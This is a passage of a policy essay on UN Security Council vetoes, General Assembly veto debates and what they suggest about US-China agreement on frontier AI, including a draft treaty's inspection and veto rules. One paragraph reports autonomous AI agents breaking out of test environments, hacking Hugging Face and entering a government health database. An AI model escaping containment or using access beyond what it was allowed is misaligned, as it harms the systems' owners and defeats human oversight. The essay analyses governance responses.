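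Two more debates followed in the autumn of 2026. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American draft to keep a panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Iran. The vote was 11 to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining (Lederer, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). The Assembly met on 1 October, the last day the 2022 resolution allowed. China blamed the dispute on the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal and American strikes on Iran, and the European Union's delegate defended the panel. *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said the initiative could not replace effective action by the Council, and that he was due to send the Council a summary of the discussion.

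The debate on Western Sahara came too late to help the UN mission there. The mission's mandate ran out a day after Russia's veto, and the Assembly did not meet until 10 November. The Associated Press' *UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara enters liquidation phase after mandate expires* (2026) reports that by then the mission was in liquidation, with plans to send staff home and close a dozen facilities. A wait of ten working days is reasonable for a debate about a long war, but too long when a mandate is about to expire.

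*La Asamblea General de la ONU debate el veto ruso* (Observer, 2026), an account on a pro-Sahrawi website, describes the first day of the debate. Russia denied sole responsibility for the mission's end, pointing to its own defeated draft. The United States defended its plan for Moroccan autonomy and said a referendum on the territory's future was unworkable. Liechtenstein, the initiative's author, called the veto a symptom of the UN's wider failure to keep its promises to the Sahrawi people. According to *La Asamblea General de la ONU deja al descubierto las diferencias* (García, 2026), Latvia said its vote for the American draft had not meant recognising Moroccan sovereignty.

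The Assembly took no decision on the territory's status that day. Speakers continued on 11 November, and the Assembly scheduled a third sitting for 23 November (Observer, 2026, *La Asamblea General de la ONU reanuda mañana el debate*).

### What the Assembly achieved on Ukraine and Gaza

The Assembly did more in its emergency sessions. On 2 March 2022, days after Russia's first veto on the invasion, it adopted a resolution deploring Russia's aggression. In November 2022 it recommended an international register of the damage Russia had caused in Ukraine. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, set up the register six months later. The register is based in The Hague and records evidence and claims, which could matter if Ukraine ever receives compensation. The Assembly later demanded that Russia return the Ukrainian children it had taken.

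Support for Ukraine in these votes is not universal. On 24 February 2026 the Assembly adopted a Ukrainian text by 107 votes to 12, with 51 abstentions, according to Business Magazine's *US abstains from voting on anti-Russian resolution on Ukraine* (2026), which relies on the Russian news agency TASS. The United States abstained, four years after proposing the Council draft that Russia vetoed.

In May 2024, three weeks after the United States vetoed full UN membership for Palestine, the General Assembly gave Palestine extra rights in Assembly proceedings. That September it demanded that Israel end its presence in the occupied Palestinian territory. In December it demanded an immediate, unconditional and permanent ceasefire in Gaza, the release of all hostages and access to aid. It also called for a conference on a two-state solution, which met in New York in July 2025. The Assembly endorsed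 the resulting declaration by 142 votes to 10, with 12 abstentions.

The Assembly could not make Russia withdraw or Israel stop fighting. It achieved more when it did not need the cooperation of the state it was criticising. It could change Palestine's status within the Assembly, and European governments could set up a damage register without Russia's consent.

The General Assembly doesn't need an emergency session for this kind of work. It used ordinary resolutions to set up a body in December 2016 to collect evidence for trials over crimes in Syria, and another in June 2023 to find out what had happened to Syria's missing people.

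### Have the debates deterred vetoes?

Russia thinks the initiative has failed. In *Statement by Deputy Permanent Representative Anna Evstigneeva at a UNGA Meeting*, a November 2025 speech, Evstigneeva counted 17 vetoes since April 2022, compared with six in the two and a half years before. She said the debates had cost the UN about $1 million and had no practical effect.

Her comparison exaggerates the increase. She described both periods as two and a half years long, but the later one lasted more than three and a half, so the rate roughly doubled instead of nearly tripling. Her total also matches United Nations University's list only if vetoed amendments are excluded. Russia itself vetoed two of these in February 2025, but she told the Assembly that only the United States had used the veto that year.

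When the Assembly adopted the initiative, Sweden, speaking for the five Nordic countries, said the veto had blocked Council action 17 times in the previous five years, which gives a longer baseline. The table compares these counts and the yearly rates calculated from them.

| Period | Vetoes | Per year | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to April 2022 | 17 | 3.4 | Times a veto blocked Council action (Nordic countries) |
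| December 2019 to April 2022 | 6 | 2.5 | Uses of the veto (Evstigneeva) |
| April 2022 to November 2025 | 17 | 4.8 | Uses of the veto, apparently without amendments (Evstigneeva) |
| April 2022 to October 2026 | 22 | 4.9 | Occasions listed by United Nations University, plus the Iran panel and Western Sahara |

Sources use different counting units and disagree on the number of Assembly meetings. The United Nations' *General Assembly Delegates Demand Overhaul of Security Council Veto* (2025) reports that 17 vetoes had led to 17 Assembly meetings by November 2025. United Nations University lists 19 occasions by that date, 13 of them followed by debates under the initiative.

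Vetoes became more frequent by any of these counts. In March 2025, Philémon Yang, then the Assembly's president, regretted the rise and asked members to consider how to make the debates "more binding", according to Global Issues' *UN Assembly President calls for just and lasting peace in Ukraine* (2025). A year later, Security Council Report concluded that the initiative had not curtailed use of the veto.

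This doesn't show that the debates had no effect, because the Council was dealing with different wars in each period. Ten of the 22 later cases were about Gaza or Palestinian membership. Excluding them lowers the rate to about 2.7 a year, below the Nordic figure for the earlier period, but that comparison is also unfair because about half of the earlier vetoes were about Syria. No one can know how many vetoes the Gaza war would have brought without the initiative.

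More vetoes could be a sign that the initiative is working. In 2023, Liechtenstein's ambassador, Christian Wenaweser, accepted that the prospect of a debate would not deter every veto, but he hoped it would embolden elected members to propose texts that most states wanted. If those members now force votes on drafts they would once have dropped, some hidden vetoes will become public, and the count will rise.

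American behaviour is stronger evidence that the initiative does not deter vetoes. In April 2023 the American delegate praised the initiative and promised to use the veto only in "rare, extraordinary circumstances". The United States then cast eight vetoes in the two years from October 2023. It may well regard the Gaza war as extraordinary, but the promise did not restrain it much.

### What the defenders say

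Supporters argue that the initiative also makes a permanent member listen to the rest of the UN's members, most of which have no seat on the Council. Costa Rica's delegate said in the first debate that the Assembly was ending the Council's "monologue". In March 2024, after the American veto of a Gaza ceasefire resolution, the ten elected Council members made their first joint statement in the Assembly. Luxembourg, speaking also for Belgium and the Netherlands, said in 2025 that the debates had made clear that a veto carries an obligation to answer to all member states.

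As Russia points out, the Council's meetings are usually public, so the vetoing state's speech in the Assembly often adds little. The replies are more useful. In its statement on Western Sahara, for instance, Latvia explained how far its support for the American draft went, which other governments could not have learned from its vote alone.

There is weaker evidence that the debates help the Council reach compromises. In July 2022 Denmark suggested that the elected members' "collective voice of conscience" may have helped the Council renew aid deliveries to Syria after a Russian veto. But the Council agreed on the renewal on 12 July and the Assembly didn't debate the veto until 21 July, so only the expectation of a debate could have helped. Russia also got the length of renewal it wanted. The Assembly debated Russia's 2023 veto on Syrian aid too, but the Council did not restore the authorisation.

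Russia says that its veto of the American draft on Gaza on 22 March 2024 made room for the elected members' ceasefire resolution three days later. That may be true, but the Assembly did not debate the veto until 8 April, so the debate itself could not have led to the resolution.

The Assembly has since tried to make its veto debates more useful. Its presidents were already writing informal summaries of them, and in Resolution 79/327, adopted on 5 September 2025, the Assembly asked that these include "recommendations for action". Mexico and the ACT group were among those who pushed for this. The Assembly also used the resolution to call on states to refrain from measures that impede action against atrocities. Many governments wanted that passage to mention the veto, but some permanent members prevented it. That November the United States said it opposed any change to the veto and any initiative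 that would circumvent the Charter.

The scholars Oona Hathaway and Stewart Patrick have been cited in support of going further by creating a standing working group. After each veto, it would help members decide whether to seek a resolution, draft it and gather votes. Security Council Report warns that this could add bureaucracy to what interested governments already do. But those governments had not obtained a resolution in any of the first 14 debates, so a working group seems worth trying.

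## What does the record suggest about great-power agreement on frontier AI?

No permanent member has vetoed a draft resolution on AI, apparently because nobody has put one to a vote. The Council has discussed AI since July 2023, when the United Kingdom called the first meeting on it. At a debate in September 2025, members disagreed about whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to national rules, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. In *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, concludes that a dedicated Council body on AI would need a consensus that the permanent five do not have. It recommends smaller steps, such as regular briefings and better use of the Council's existing experts.

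The Security Council's five permanent members have mostly agreed on AI in the General Assembly, but on texts that require little of them. The Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI in March 2024 and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use the technology that July, both without a vote. The exceptions came when a text affected the interests of one of the five. Russia was one of two states to vote against a resolution on military AI in December 2024, and the United States was one of two to vote against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI in February 2026.

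### The Council's meeting on frontier AI

France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and called a ministerial meeting for the 23rd. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The UN's scientific panel had just described how a swarm of OpenAI's autonomous agents broke out of their test environments and, in July, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, the Australian prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics.

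According to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, told members that they faced a threat "that none can contain alone". He asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and how dangerous they are. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do.

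The most detailed proposal reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with common safety tests and a system for states to verify each other's commitments. The biological weapons ban is probably the easiest of these to agree on, because the leading developers would give up very little, whereas verification would require them to let a rival inspect their most valuable projects.

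The United States and China, whose companies lead the field, disagreed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while China called for shared rules. A limit on the most capable systems would bind American developers first, since Chinese companies are some months behind. China's call for rules is therefore weak evidence that it would accept foreign inspectors in its own data centres.

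The Council returned to new technology on 24 November, in an open debate on conflict resolution. Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to verify risks, and independent oversight (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China's president, Xi Jinping, began a state visit to Washington on the same day as the September meeting. By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news story on ChinaTechNews, quotes both official summaries, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", Trump's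 preferred term, and said that China had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese summary uses "AI".

Neither summary explains what counts as an incident, so a government that wants to keep an embarrassing accident quiet can decide that it didn't qualify. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

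On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. This goes further than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the evidence for the new agreement is Bessent's account in a television interview, and he described no way of checking the agreement.

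Both governments had promised another round of the dialogue in November. Bessent's account of the trip in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) doesn't mention one, so it is unclear whether it took place. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

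These are small steps, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the September summit. Still, the two governments took these steps within two months, and no third country could block them.

### The case for pessimism

Few writers have directly compared the Council's record with AI. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* points out that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945, while AI develops faster than diplomats can agree. The Center on International Cooperation adds that the Council was built to deal with identifiable actors, but AI incidents often involve private companies and systems that outsiders can't easily observe. Most of the other arguments, on both sides, are inferred from the record.

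The pessimistic inference is that a body that needs all five permanent members to agree will stall whenever a rule binds one of them. Most of the vetoes on Syria, Ukraine and Gaza protected the vetoing state or a government it supported. Agreement on frontier AI looks harder still. The leading developers are in the United States and China, so any serious limit would apply to at least two permanent members, whereas the Council could restrain Libya or North Korea without restraining any.

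The permanent members have long neglected the obligatory abstention rule, which supports this reading. If an AI agreement relied on governments to step aside when others accused them, they would probably neglect that requirement too.

Accusations about AI may also be easier to dispute than accusations about chemical weapons. After the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, investigators had victims and a known nerve agent, and Russia still rejected their finding. A charge that a government had secretly trained a forbidden model might depend on satellite pictures of a data centre, its power consumption and a few informants. The accused government could offer an innocent explanation for most of this evidence.

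### Why AI might be different

The powers' interests conflicted in the three wars, but they may not conflict in the same way over AI. In Syria, Russia wanted Assad to stay in power and the United States wanted him gone. Neither Washington nor Beijing would gain from an AI system that no one can control. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts say the same of extinction and of terrorists armed with AI, though they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

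That disagreement matters because a leader who thinks loss of control is unlikely will see a limit on AI as a concession to a rival rather than as protection. Even a worried leader may prefer that the other side slow down first. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together." A shared danger gives the two governments a reason to talk, but they would still have to agree on what each gives up.

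Cold War arms control is a better reason for hope. Vetoes were even more frequent then than in the past decade, yet the United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites some of these as precedents for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. A 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the START treaty of 1991 required each side to phase out more than four thousand warheads. The Council also endorsed the Iran nuclear deal in July 2015, the same month Russia vetoed a tribunal on the downing of the Malaysian airliner.

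A high veto count is therefore a poor reason to rule out an AI agreement. The kind of agreement matters more. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the permanent five keep their nuclear weapons while other members promised not to acquire any, so it is weak evidence that the five will restrain themselves. The test cap and START are better precedents because they bound both superpowers, although they were bilateral, so no other permanent member had a vote on them.

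The nuclear comparison also has a technical weakness. A limit on the computing power used to train AI would become less effective over time, while a warhead limit means much the same from year to year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. The parties would have to keep tightening the limit, and any of them could refuse each time.

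### Monitoring bodies

The permanent members have found it easier to agree on rules than to keep anyone in place to check compliance. In Syria, Russia voted to remove Assad's chemical weapons and later ended the investigation into who was still using them. Similarly, in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea, arguing that the sanctions were out of date and needed regular review. But the panel had reported on Russia's own violations. Kenyon (2026), in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*, a sharply critical newsletter article, says the panel's last report confirmed several of these violations.

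The sanctions on North Korea stayed in force after the panel closed. Later that year eleven governments, including Japan, South Korea and the United States, set up their own monitoring team outside the UN. The team can publish evidence, but Russia can more easily dismiss that evidence as the work of its opponents.

The 2015 Iran deal included a mechanism called snapback, meant to get around the veto. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and monitoring in return for relief from UN sanctions. If a party to the deal complained of serious violations, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief. A permanent member could veto that resolution but not the return of the sanctions, which is why Daily Excelsior's *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran ‘snapback’ sanctions ahead of deadline* calls the process "veto-proof".

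France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. On 19 September, a draft resolution to continue sanctions relief received four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to CGTN's *UN Security Council fails to extend Iran sanctions relief* (2025). A week later, a Russian and Chinese attempt to extend the relief failed by the same margin. The UN Secretariat considers that the sanctions returned on 27 September.

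Russia and China say the UN sanctions on Iran never returned. Before the first vote, Russia argued that there were "no legal or political or procedural reasons" to invoke snapback (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). At a Council meeting in June 2026, both countries insisted that the Council had finished considering Iran's nuclear programme. The United States complained that they were blocking a report from the revived sanctions committee, and Liberia proposed that the UN Secretariat report in the meantime (United Nations, *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*).

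Snapback had revived a panel of experts along with the sanctions, but the panel's mandate ran only until 26 September 2026. Renewing it required an ordinary resolution, which Russia and China vetoed on 17 September. Russia said the panel had no legal basis because Resolution 2231, which had endorsed the nuclear deal, expired in October 2025. According to Anadolu, the United States said the two countries wanted "to stifle reporting that implicates their own activities". The sanctions are still in effect, according to Lederer, but the UN experts can no longer monitor them.

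Snapback protected the sanctions, but not the investigators, from a veto. This suggests that an AI agreement should give inspectors a mandate that lasts until the parties agree to end it. Even then, no voting rule can make a major power enforce sanctions it rejects. Snapback was also aimed at Iran, which has no veto and far less power than the states judging it, whereas an AI agreement would need a mechanism that works against the United States or China.

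### Who decides in a draft AI treaty?

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, have written a complete draft agreement to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs), a limit that some models available in 2025 had already exceeded. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, and any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

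An Executive Council would govern the agreement, starting with only the United States and China, though it could add members. Its decisions would require consensus. A technical body would track chips, monitor training and propose changes to the limits, but any Council member could veto its decisions. The technical body's director could tighten some limits immediately in an emergency, but those changes would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved them.

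The draft gives both the United States and China a veto because, Scher and colleagues say, no AI agreement is viable without them. The effect of a veto would depend on what happens by default, and under this draft it would favour caution. The ban on large training runs would stay in force without a renewal vote, so neither country could end it by blocking one. Medium-sized runs would need written approval on site from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either country could stop the training by refusing.

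Elsewhere it would favour delay. Either country could refuse to make an emergency limit permanent. The Executive Council would also appoint the technical body's director and adopt its budget, so a member that disliked the inspectors could leave them without a leader or money. The current search for a Secretary-General shows how long permanent members can hold up an appointment.

Suppose the United States accused China of hiding a data centre. American officials could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspect site, but the Executive Council would have to approve it. If that decision needs consensus like the others, China could block it. China could also veto the technical body's order to pause the training. The United States could do the same if China accused it.

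The accuser would still have options. The draft supports each country's own intelligence gathering, including by satellite, and provides a process for settling disputes. If that failed, states could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the other side's AI development. Doing this to a nuclear power could start a war. A more realistic threat is to leave the agreement and resume training, and Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day consider this.

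The United States could not make that threat when Russia vetoed the Security Council's Syria investigation, because it had no matching commitment of its own to withdraw. Under a bilateral AI agreement, each side's restraint would depend on the other's, so an accused country that refused an inspection could lose the deal. This deters cheating only if the accused country still wants the deal. A government that believed it was months away from a decisive lead might accept the loss.

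The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as a model for challenge inspections, has a stronger rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes to stop it. No member requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years. In an agreement with two members, the equivalent rule would let an inspection proceed unless both objected. Washington and Beijing would each give up the power to block inspections of their own sites. None of the permanent five has been willing to give up the comparable power in the Security Council, the veto.
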